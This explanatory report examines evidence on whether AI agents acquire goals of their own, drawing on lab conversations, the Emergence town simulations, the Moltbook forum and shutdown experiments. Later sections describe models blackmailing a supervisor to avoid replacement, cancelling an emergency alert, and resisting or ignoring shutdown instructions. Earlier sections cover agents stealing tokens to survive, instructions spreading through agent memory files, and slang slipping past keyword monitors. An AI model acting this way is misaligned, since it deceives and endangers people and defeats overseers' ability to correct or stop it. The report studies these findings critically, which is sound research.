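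It is less clear that the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher loves owls, the student may pick up only the concept of owls and mention them more readily in its answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often shift toward related traits as well, which fits a looser change than copying one exact preference. Either way, reading the training data would not reveal the problem, so developers have to test the student.

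### How the three results answer the four questions

| Result | Where the behavior came from | Did it outlast the run? | Was it about the system's own future? | Was it pursued at a cost to the assigned objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots | Reward for points, through the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Pricing programs | Reward for profit, through the tables | Yes | No | No |
| Subliminal learning | A preference chosen by experimenters, through the student's weights | Yes | No | Not tested |

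A habit or a taste persisted in all three results, but the bots' objective was still points and the pricing programs' objective was still profit. A program that punishes a rival gives up some profit for a few rounds, but its table assigns punishment a higher value because of the profit that follows. Though the drift from English frustrated the researchers, it didn't lower the bots' scores, because their objective didn't include English.

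Subliminal learning bears most directly on whether AI systems acquire goals about their future, because a company may train a new model on an older one's output and pass on the older model's traits. Hatami and colleagues note that these traits can include harmful behavior. But a model can influence its successor without having any goal for it. In these experiments, the teacher wrote numbers because researchers asked it to, and nothing suggests that it was trying to shape the student.

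## Models left to talk in laboratories: conversations, conventions and simulated worlds

The Facebook bots and the pricing programs acquired lasting habits through training, but they were also trained to raise a score. Researchers have since let language models with fixed weights talk to each other with little or no assigned task. If models have aims of their own that assigned work usually displaces, these conversations should be a good place to find them.

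### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's testing) for its model Claude Opus 4. One section covers conversations between two copies of the model. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes two of the prompts, "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and self-awareness.

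An experimenter quoted in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* recalls that basically all the conversations moved from philosophy to spirals of gratitude, then to something like spiritual bliss. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* reproduces a late stage, in which copies of the model exchange "Namaste" and praying-hands emoji until one writes only "[Perfect stillness]". An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

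This consistency rules out a fluke of one conversation, but it doesn't show that the copies wanted anything beyond the conversation. A system trying to stay in operation would be unlikely to respond with silence.

Newer models drift to other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in which Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was still the most common topic for Opus 4, at about 35 percent. That is far below 90 percent, probably because this test recorded only each conversation's main topic. The most common topic was "performativity" for Opus 4.6 and uncertainty for Mythos Preview.

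The endings also changed across models. About a third of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in capitalized affirmations and infinity symbols, but this ending disappeared in the 4.5 and later models. Well over half of the conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 shrank to single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to stop.

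The conversations ran for 30 turns, so a goodbye at turn 20 only produced another turn. The two copies were describing this situation accurately, which is a simpler explanation for that last ending than a wish to keep going.

### How each reply becomes the next prompt

When two copies of a model talk, each reply becomes the other copy's prompt and both copies have the same biases, whereas a person talking to a model brings different interests to the conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the spiritual talk to this loop. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, which left it with a slight bias toward such subjects, and the bias accumulates as the copies reply to each other.

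Some invented numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose 2 percent of the first message is about spirituality, and each reply raises the share by 15 percent of its previous value. The share after n replies is

2 × 1.15^n percent

This comes to about 16 percent after 15 replies and 100 percent after 28. If a person writes every second message and keeps the share in those messages at 2 percent, the model's replies never get above 2.3 percent. Real models read the whole conversation, so their drift would be less regular.

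The loop also weakens the models' original instructions, which usually appear only once, at the start of a conversation that keeps growing. After thirty messages of 150 words, a 100-word instruction makes up about 2 percent of the context. Its influence shrinks less than its share of the text, because developers train models to give instructions extra weight.

Nothing in the loop supplies a new objective to replace the old one, because nobody scores the replies and so no behavior earns a reward. Each model continues the text in front of it, which is enough to change the subject or the tone. An objective would have to do more, such as bring the agents back to the same outcome after a disruption.

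### Agents that took their partner's side

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents stopped following their assignments during negotiations. One agent acted for a customer and the other for a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each had its own tools, private instructions and a private description of a good result. The two could exchange only messages. The study paired 22 customer models, counting different settings of the same model separately, with three sellers and collected more than 2,500 conversations.

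"Echoing" here means that an agent drops its assigned identity and talks or decides like its partner. In one negotiation, the customer's agent began to propose packages as though it worked for the hotel. The hotel's agent went along and accepted one.

Echoing rates ranged from 5 to 70 percent across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the type of sale, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10 percent. GPT-4o echoed in 17 percent of conversations about supply purchasing and 58 percent of those about car sales. GPT-4o also judged which conversations contained echoing, including its own, and agreed with human reviewers on 91 percent of a sample of 150. These are 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the spread between models suggests that echoing depends heavily on training.

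Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because training data emphasizes business roles. This seems plausible, since chatbots are mostly used to serve customers and almost never to act as customers.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which fits the idea that instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, and when they did, it was usually around turn 3 or 4, so length can't be the only cause. Giving models more time to reason hardly helped, and models that reasoned before answering still echoed 32.8 percent of the time, compared with 37.7 percent for the others. Telling customer agents that the hotel's revenue was not their concern did not eliminate echoing either.

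The best remedy was to make each agent state its role in every message, which puts the role back into the context. This cut echoing to 9 percent, although Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test it on the Gemini models, which included the worst performer.

An echoing agent gives up progress on its assigned objective, so the answer to the fourth question about goals is yes. But the agent has only picked up a manner, and sometimes a side, from its partner's messages, and this ends with the conversation, so it has not acquired a goal of its own. Giving up progress on an assigned objective is therefore evidence of a competing goal only if the agent consistently pursues something else.

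Echoing is also easy to miss, because an operator who only counted bookings would not have noticed it. About 93 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those that did.

A shared task seems to keep agents on topic, at least for a while. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, had groups of three agents solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and code. They collected 41,330 records of these discussions and found that most messages contained answers, reasoning or both. However, each agent spoke at most three times, and echoing usually began later.

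### How a group settles on a word

When more than two models talk, they can also come to agree on things that nobody chose for them. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) traces two decades of work on this through the "naming game," in which members of a group meet in pairs and each proposes a name for the same thing. They learn whether the names matched but can't see what the rest of the group is doing. When Baronchelli and Damon Centola had people play for rewards in 2015, one name took over in groups where anyone could meet anyone, while local names could coexist in more restricted networks.

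In 2025, Ashery, Baronchelli and a colleague ran a similar game with language models. Shared conventions again emerged without a leader. The groups could also develop a collective bias, a preference for one option that the models did not show when tested alone.

A small asymmetry in how agents react to each other is enough to give a group a preference that its members don't show alone. Suppose 100 agents choose between words A and B, and an agent on its own picks each equally often. When two agents choose different words, the one that said B switches to A with probability 0.6, and the one that said A switches to B with probability 0.5. Each mismatch then adds an average of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 users of A. A group that starts evenly split will almost certainly end up using A, after about 500 mismatches. Testing one agent alone can't reveal the asymmetry, because it appears only after a mismatch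 with another agent.

Ashery and colleagues also introduced committed minorities, agents that kept using a different word whatever their partners said. A large enough minority could overturn an established convention, and the size required depended on the model. An outsider who controlled a few such agents could therefore change what the whole group does. Baronchelli adds that in later experiments, changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse the preference that individual agents had shown.

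None of these groups acquired an objective. A convention settles how a group's members do something, such as which side of the road they drive on, while an objective is what they are trying to bring about. One way to tell them apart is to move an agent to a group that uses a different word. An agent following a convention should switch to the new word, since the old one no longer helps it coordinate, whereas an agent with an objective should look for another way to reach the same result.

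Conventions can still help a group pursue an objective that comes from elsewhere. Baronchelli argues that the shorthand the OpenAI agents used in July 2026 helped them organize an attack but did not cause it.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Emergence, a New York company that builds agents for businesses, left models together for much longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's first study, which put ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 locations. The agents had over 120 tools and could vote on proposals, write public posts and exchange credits. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and three kinds of memory: a log of events, a diary, and notes on its relationships. Rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had working tools for all three.

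The worlds differed only in the models that ran the agents:

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98 percent in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with real dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose very quickly | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then leveled off | The most votes, with approval near 55 percent |

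Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report one representative run. They say the exact numbers varied but the overall pattern held. They also found that models behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves.

Emergence set the rules of this town so that agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. An agent gathering resources there was therefore responding to the rules. Such pressure evidently does not give every model an effective survival drive. The agents running on GPT-5-mini all died without organizing to prevent it, and according to Verdict, Emergence also reported that one agent chose to "self-terminate."

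The mixed world produced the clearest case of a plan for the future. Its agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The survivors then spent several days preparing a welcome protocol, rules for preserving the town's history and a public letter to the newcomer. In the letter, they argued that a fourth member would improve the group's "Byzantine fault tolerance," its ability to reach agreement when some members fail or lie. Under the standard rule, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so the three agents would need a fourth to tolerate even one.

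The plan concerned another AI system and lasted for days through memory and public documents, so it meets part of the definition of a goal about the future. But Lux was never created. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, although according to the logs nobody ever used the function that creates an agent. Agents determined to have a successor would presumably have noticed that it was missing. The idea also depended heavily on the platform, which had supplied the deaths, the voting system and the means of adding members. Because the agents had no outside task, we can't tell from the plan whether they would have put Lux ahead of assigned work.

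### Told to live as long as possible

A small experiment from September 2026 shows that a prompt can easily supply a survival aim. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes trying to reproduce the self-organization of the July 2026 agents with five copies of GPT-5.6. The instructions included the sentence "Your objective is to live as long as possible." They also told the agents to watch for new tasks, but none came.

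Each agent's lifespan was the number of tokens it could write. In the first trial, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and could draw on a shared pool of 2,000, which refilled at intervals. The agents raced to claim tokens from the pool, then began leaving each other notes and trying to cooperate.

In the second, each agent started with only 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in one shared file. The agents discovered that the tool for drawing tokens from the pool could also take them from other agents' budgets. This was originally a programming mistake, and snats had not told them about it. They agreed in the shared file to take tokens from others, and one agent took 1,750 from another.

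The survival aim came from the prompt, but nobody suggested taking tokens from other agents. Taking them was an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, on a very small scale.

The two trials differed in budget, naming and means of communication, so nobody can say which change turned cooperation into theft. There was also no control group. A useful one would keep the token budget but replace the survival instruction with an ordinary task, such as writing a short story. If the agents still took each other's tokens after finishing the story, the survival instruction would no longer explain the theft.

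### "The ledger remembers"

Emergence's second study, published in September 2026, followed eight small populations of agents over days and weeks. Within days, agents invented expressions without being asked or rewarded for it, and other agents picked up the expressions.

Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's models called independent reviewers "cold hands," and those running on DeepSeek's called an agent that makes tools for others a "forge-smith." Agents running on models from the French company Mistral warned each other that "the ledger remembers," meaning that others would judge them on their past behavior. The phrase appeared more than 5,000 times. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) suggests that the agents came to use it less as a statement than as a routine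 mark.

An agent that reads a phrase in its messages or memory is more likely to write it again, and the next agent then reads it too, so the count of 5,000 uses overstates how often agents independently adopted the phrase. The same feedback loop made the two Claudes' conversation spiritual.

Baronchelli, whose research would lead him to expect such conventions, is cautious about the study. The study ran each world only once, so nobody knows how reliably the slang recurs. It also did not show that the agents had created a new language or were deliberately hiding anything. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some contained jargon that did not clearly refer to anything.

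"The ledger remembers" may be a norm, a shared expectation about behavior, and not just vocabulary, because a warning about reputation can change what an agent does. But it doesn't give an agent a goal, since an agent could heed it while building a library or planning a theft.

### Whether models make up words "to talk"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has said that models make up new combinations of word pieces "apparently to talk." The claim that they make new combinations is easy to support, because many tokens are only parts of words and models can join them into words that no person has used. "Forge-smith" is a mild example. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, a Czech television report, says that the July 2026 agents sometimes used strings of abbreviations and characters that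 people could hardly decipher. Most of Emergence's published examples, though, are ordinary English words with new meanings.

It is harder to establish that the purpose was "to talk". The expressions appeared in messages and other agents adopted them, so they probably helped agents communicate. That could happen without any agent wanting a new language. In the naming game, players develop a shared word even though each pair is only trying to match.

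Another possible reason, suggested by Niall Curry of Birmingham and reported by ČT24, is that agents are making communication more efficient and reducing the computing it requires. This would explain abbreviations but not the metaphors. One agent used 13 words to write "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time," when "a paper that three independent reviewers improved" takes seven.

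To narrow this down, researchers could replace "cold hands" with "independent reviewers" in every message before delivery and see whether the agents work together any worse. If they did, the phrase would be carrying information that the plain version leaves out; otherwise it would be a habit of style. To test separately whether the agents are hiding their meaning from people, researchers could tell some groups that people read their messages and others that nobody does.

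### Why strange wording slows people down

Oversight becomes harder whichever explanation is right. ČT24 reports that the longer Emergence's agents talked, the less intelligible they became to people. SmarterArticles quotes Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, distinguishing observability from understandability. A complete log of messages is of limited use to people who can't tell what the messages mean.

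Reading agents' messages is slow even when the agents write plainly. Chun and Ahmed's two human annotators needed 5 to 8 minutes for each record, which held no more than nine messages. At 5 minutes each, one person would need more than 3,400 hours to read all 41,330 records. The annotators read a sample of 400, and a model labeled the full set. The model's labels matched the annotators' 92 percent of the time, but it applied five categories that people had already worked out from ordinary English.

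Slang makes a problem take longer to understand. If one message in ten contains an expression that takes a minute to look up, reading 12,000 messages takes an extra 20 hours. Slang can also delay detection, because a filter that searches for "reviewer" will miss "cold hands."

Familiar words with changed meanings may be the most troublesome, since a reader has no reason to look them up. Agents running on DeepSeek's models often used "demurrage" to mean a tax on idle wealth. In shipping, the word means a charge for keeping a vessel too long, and a supervisor who knew only that meaning could mistake a message about redistributing credits for one about late deliveries.

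## Moltbook in early 2026: a public forum for agents

In the laboratory conversations, researchers could read every message and stop the exchange at any time. Nobody had that control over Moltbook, a forum modeled on Reddit that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. AI agents posted, commented and voted there, and people were supposed only to watch. Within days, posts about a new religion, private languages and the end of humanity were shared worldwide as signs that machines were organizing themselves, though most were poor evidence of that. Moltbook did show how a short text file can direct a very large number of agents.

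### Why the agents kept coming back

Most of Moltbook's members ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and give it tasks through messaging apps. A timer called the heartbeat prompts the agent to work through a checklist, every 30 minutes by default. Owners can extend the agent with "skills," add-ons that contain written instructions and sometimes code.

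Moltbook was one of these skills. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how it worked:

1. The skill told the agent to add a line to its own heartbeat checklist.
2. That line told the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it.
3. The file told the agent to check for new posts and consider commenting or posting.

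The agents earned nothing for taking part. They participated because they were following the checklist in Moltbook's instructions, which also included the line "be the friend who shows up."

OpenClaw also stores an agent's character and notes in text files. SOUL.md describes its personality and how it should behave, and MEMORY.md holds what it has learned. *ZoneClaw* (2026) writes the context at the start of a session as

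C₀ = W ∥ u

where W is the saved files, u is the owner's instruction, and the bars mean that the first is placed before the second. Both the owner and the agent can change W, and whatever they save there carries over to later sessions.

### The posts that caused alarm

The religion was called Crustafarianism and revered lobsters. According to its founding post, the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report, lists its five tenets, which include "memory is sacred," "the heartbeat is prayer" and "context is consciousness." One owner said his agent had invented the faith and built its website while he slept. The tenets closely follow how OpenClaw works, so either an agent or a person could have assembled them from the agent's setup files.

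Other posts complained about owners. In one, an agent said it had turned a 47-page PDF into a polished summary and its owner had then asked for something shorter. It claimed to be deleting its memory files in response. A copy of the post on X drew more than 2 million views. Some agents called humanity obsolete. Others discussed communicating in ways that people could not follow, which revived the 2017 story about Facebook's bots.

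Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity." Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was also impressed at first but soon called it "a dumpster fire," according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The computer scientist Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data, which is the role-play explanation. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

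### Who could post as an agent

The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The average is a poor guide to the typical owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had registered 500,000 accounts using one OpenClaw agent. In the data behind *MoltGraph* (2026), Schlicht's X account was linked to 2,328 agents, and no other account was linked to more than four.

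Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person with a simple script could post as one. The database also exposed the secret keys that agents used to log in, and anyone who copied a key could post under that agent's name. Wiz was able to edit an existing post. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* separately reported the same flaw. Posts from those first days therefore don't prove what agents wrote or wanted.

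### Telling agents from people by their timing

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. An agent woken by a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person tells an agent to post whenever they feel like it. Li measured the unevenness of each account's posting with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

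Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a CoV of 1.3. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

The data covered 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the 55,932 accounts, only 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Li classified 15.3 percent of those 9,838 as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

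Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had gone viral:

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in its share of posts after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |
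| "My human" stories | Not classified | 3.9-fold |

Based on timing alone, Li traces three of the six themes to accounts considered human-influenced. Li adds a fourth theme, hostility to humans, because it faded sharply after Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login, which owners then had to restore. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account.

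These figures describe first posters. They don't give the share of all viral posts that people wrote or prompted, which remains unknown.

### How the timing test could err

An agent can post at irregular intervals without human prompting. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random fraction p of its visits, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its visits therefore has a CoV of 0.71, which is too high for Li to count it as autonomous. The CoV is even higher, about 2.6, for an agent that posts every half hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on a laptop that its owner closes overnight. Li would put that agent in the most irregular group even though nobody prompted any of its posts.

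The timing of posts can suggest when a person intervened, but it can't identify whose idea a post was. A person can schedule advertisements to post at regular intervals, and an agent that posts on a regular schedule may talk about consciousness because its owner wrote that interest into its SOUL.md file.

Li regards the shutdown as the main check on the method, but the evidence from it is inconsistent. Li writes that human-influenced accounts returned first, making up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, but also that agents on a heartbeat resumed before their owners re-engaged. Every agent needed a new login, which required a person to act, so an early return may only mean that the owner was paying attention.

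A theme's fall in popularity is weak evidence too. "My human" stories fell further than three of the four themes Li attributes to people, but Li blames that on a disruption to the platform's suggestions. New topics also lose their appeal even when no one withdraws support.

A revision of Li's study weakened the case further. In the first version, dated 7 February, irregular accounts were somewhat more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to post promotional material. Both patterns disappeared in the version of 12 February, which covered more days and used stricter rules. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted on which to test the method.

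Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is therefore too strong. The study still gives good reason to reject the original claim, because nobody has shown that any of these themes began with an agent acting alone.

### Whether the agents changed each other

If Moltbook's agents were picking up aims from each other, their later posts should show some sign of it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs of this by converting each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

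To test the effect of votes, they divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next block moved toward the best-rated posts and away from the worst-rated. On average it did neither, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. They then compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterward. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on. The most active agents changed least, and no agents stayed influential for long.

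Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to 9 March and found little conversation through which agents could influence each other. More than 91 percent of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and nearly 65 percent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

Other work found that agents were more responsive. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles toward the kinds of content that earned upvotes. *MoltGraph* found that comments often set off rapid activity by other agents. This is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's result, since an agent can react to a comment within minutes and be unchanged a week later. The drift toward upvoted content contradicts their result more directly.

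Changes to Moltbook's instructions had a much clearer effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes and compared them with what agents did next. Limits on posting worked at once. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat file in March, daily posts fell by half.

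### How an aim could spread through notes and add-ons

The evidence mostly supports the skeptical view that Moltbook's agents were role-playing or doing what people told them. But an aim can cause trouble even if it came from a person. If one agent posts an instruction and another saves it in MEMORY.md, the second may keep following it, whether a model, a prankster or an advertiser wrote it.

Whether such a note spreads depends on how many new copies each copy produces:

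new copies = posts per day × readers per post × chance that a reader saves it × days the note lasts

Suppose an agent with the note posts it once a day, 50 agents read each post, and 1 percent of them save it. If the note lasts four days, each copy produces an average of 1 × 50 × 0.01 × 4 = 2 more, and the note spreads. If owners delete it after one day, that average falls to 0.5, and the note dies out. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones on Moltbook.

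Li, Li and Zhou's results suggest that agents rarely saved anything that changed their posts, but the study could easily miss a note that affected only a few agents or changed what they did elsewhere. Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. That may describe how most agents used the forum, but OpenClaw can keep memory between sessions because it reloads its saved files at startup.

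*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that an agent's behavior depends mainly on its character file, SOUL.md, and hardly at all on social feedback. Some agents have permission to edit this file, and the study cites documented cases in which their edits led to personality drift and hostile behavior. Editing one sentence of the file may therefore change an agent considerably more than ordinary conversation does.

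Moltbook's own growth is the best evidence that a written aim can reach many agents. Moltbook's skill included an instruction for each agent to add a line to its checklist, and the agents that did so kept returning without being told again. However, they got the aim from the platform rather than from each other.

### What the four questions show

The agents' owners, the platform's files and the models' training can explain everything that caused alarm on Moltbook, including the agents' aims, though nobody can say how much each contributed. The instruction that brought agents back to the site, for example, came from Moltbook's skill file.

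*Did it outlast the task or run?* That line did, because it stayed in the checklist. Crustafarianism had a website and a scripture that agents could add to, but a text can last even if no agent is still pursuing the goals in it. Li, Li and Zhou found no sign that agents generally carried what they discussed into later posts.

Many Moltbook posts were about the future of the agent that wrote them. One, "Memory is sacred," treats an agent's stored data as something to protect. But the agent that complained about its owner claimed to be destroying its own memory, and both posts are the sort of thing a model might write when asked to talk about life as an agent.

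No published measurement shows whether Moltbook agents put a lasting aim ahead of their assigned objectives. An agent that neglected its owner's work to protect its notes would be important evidence, but the work and the notes would both be on the owner's computer, and researchers collected only public posts. To test for this, they would need volunteers to share their agents' saved files and records of the agents' other tasks.

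### What an owner could see

Moltbook's registration process tied agents only weakly to accountable owners. A person had to confirm each registration by email and with a post on X, but about 31 percent of the X accounts that Ning Li found behind the agents had no followers, which suggests that people had created many of them just to register agents. While the database was open, no one could confidently hold even a genuine owner responsible for a post, because someone else could have written it.

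An owner could inspect SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, which *ASTELD* (2026) describes as plain text files in the user's home directory. But an agent can act on a new line in either file long before its owner reads it. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, an owner who checks once a week could miss a change for up to 336 heartbeats. Automatically comparing the files with an approved copy would shorten that delay.

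Add-ons are harder to check because an owner would have to read their code. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) notes that they can include programs that run directly on the owner's computer without the language model examining them.

Changes to Moltbook's instructions were the hardest to notice. The agent's checklist contained only an order to fetch the instruction file, so Moltbook could rewrite that file and an owner who reviewed everything saved on their own computer would see no change. Owners could have prevented this by having the agent use a saved copy and approving each update, but that would have been more work.

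The platform's management was also partly automated. Schlicht said he had not written any of its code, and according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, he left much of its moderation to his agent, Clawd Clawderberg. When Wiz reported the open database on 31 January, the first repair came 1 hour and 41 minutes after its initial message and the last after 3 hours and 12 minutes. That is quick for people, but the flaw had been there for days. An agent on a 30-minute heartbeat could have visited six times between Wiz's message and the last repair.

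### Moltbook under Meta

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. TechRadar reports that Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by then, along with 2 million posts and 13 million comments.

The forum seems to have stayed busy. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026, revised 7 October 2026) reports more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, but only about 185,000 active agents. It finds that a few posts draw most of the attention and that interest fades over time, much as it does among people. A feed that shows certain posts to everyone could also produce this pattern, so the similarity doesn't mean that the agents have motives like people's.

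It is less clear what the agents were discussing by autumn. Zerhoudi and colleagues' record ends the day before Meta confirmed the purchase, and by then nearly every community already contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. The total number of posts doesn't show whether the talk of religion and secret languages lasted.

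## Experiments on whether models protect their own or each other's continuation

On Moltbook, nobody could see whether an agent would neglect its owner's work to protect its own notes. Laboratory researchers can force that kind of choice by writing a scenario in which someone is about to shut a model down, or in which one model's honest work will lead to another's shutdown. They then count how often the model interferes. These experiments are the most direct tests of goals about the future, but a carefully written scenario can also prompt the behavior researchers are looking for.

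### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models, and Willison quotes its finding that models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals.

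In the main version, the model faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans. The technology news site VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent for leading models in this situation.

These rates don't show which pressure mattered more. Another scenario tested whether models would leak confidential documents. According to the legal research group LawAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them 4 percent of the time and GPT-4o 6 percent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so 99 or 100 percent of the time. LawAI concludes that a goal that conflicts with the user's is enough to produce subterfuge. If so, some of this behavior serves the assigned goal and has little to do with the model's own future.

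Anthropic also removed the explicit goal and kept the threat of replacement, with emails promising that the new model would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In their written reasoning, some argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the promise about the new model, and a few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup. The instrumental argument for self-preservation explains this result poorly, because a model gains little for its goal by staying if its successor would pursue that goal equally well.

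Role-play might explain this behaviour better. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to be violent offstage. The paper also points out that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

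Anthropic also tested a more extreme version, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most models canceled the alert when they faced both pressures. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and said it did not think anyone would set up current models this way (Fortune, 2025).

A 96 percent blackmail rate in such a scene therefore doesn't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office, where it could raise its concerns with someone. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the risk of scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without such language, which companies' real prompts hardly ever contain.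 This is hard to reconcile with the blackmail Anthropic saw after removing the goal, unless differences between the models or the scenes explain the discrepancy.

### Shutdown partway through a task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, ran a simpler test in which models had no secrets to exploit. As Thorstad describes it, 13 models solved a list of math problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

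Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more interested in what happened when Palisade told the models to allow shutdown. Putting that instruction in the user's message reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When Palisade added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction."

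Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result: stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 percent. The results probably differ because Palisade varied the instruction's position as well as its wording, placing it either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions.

### How much clearer instructions changed

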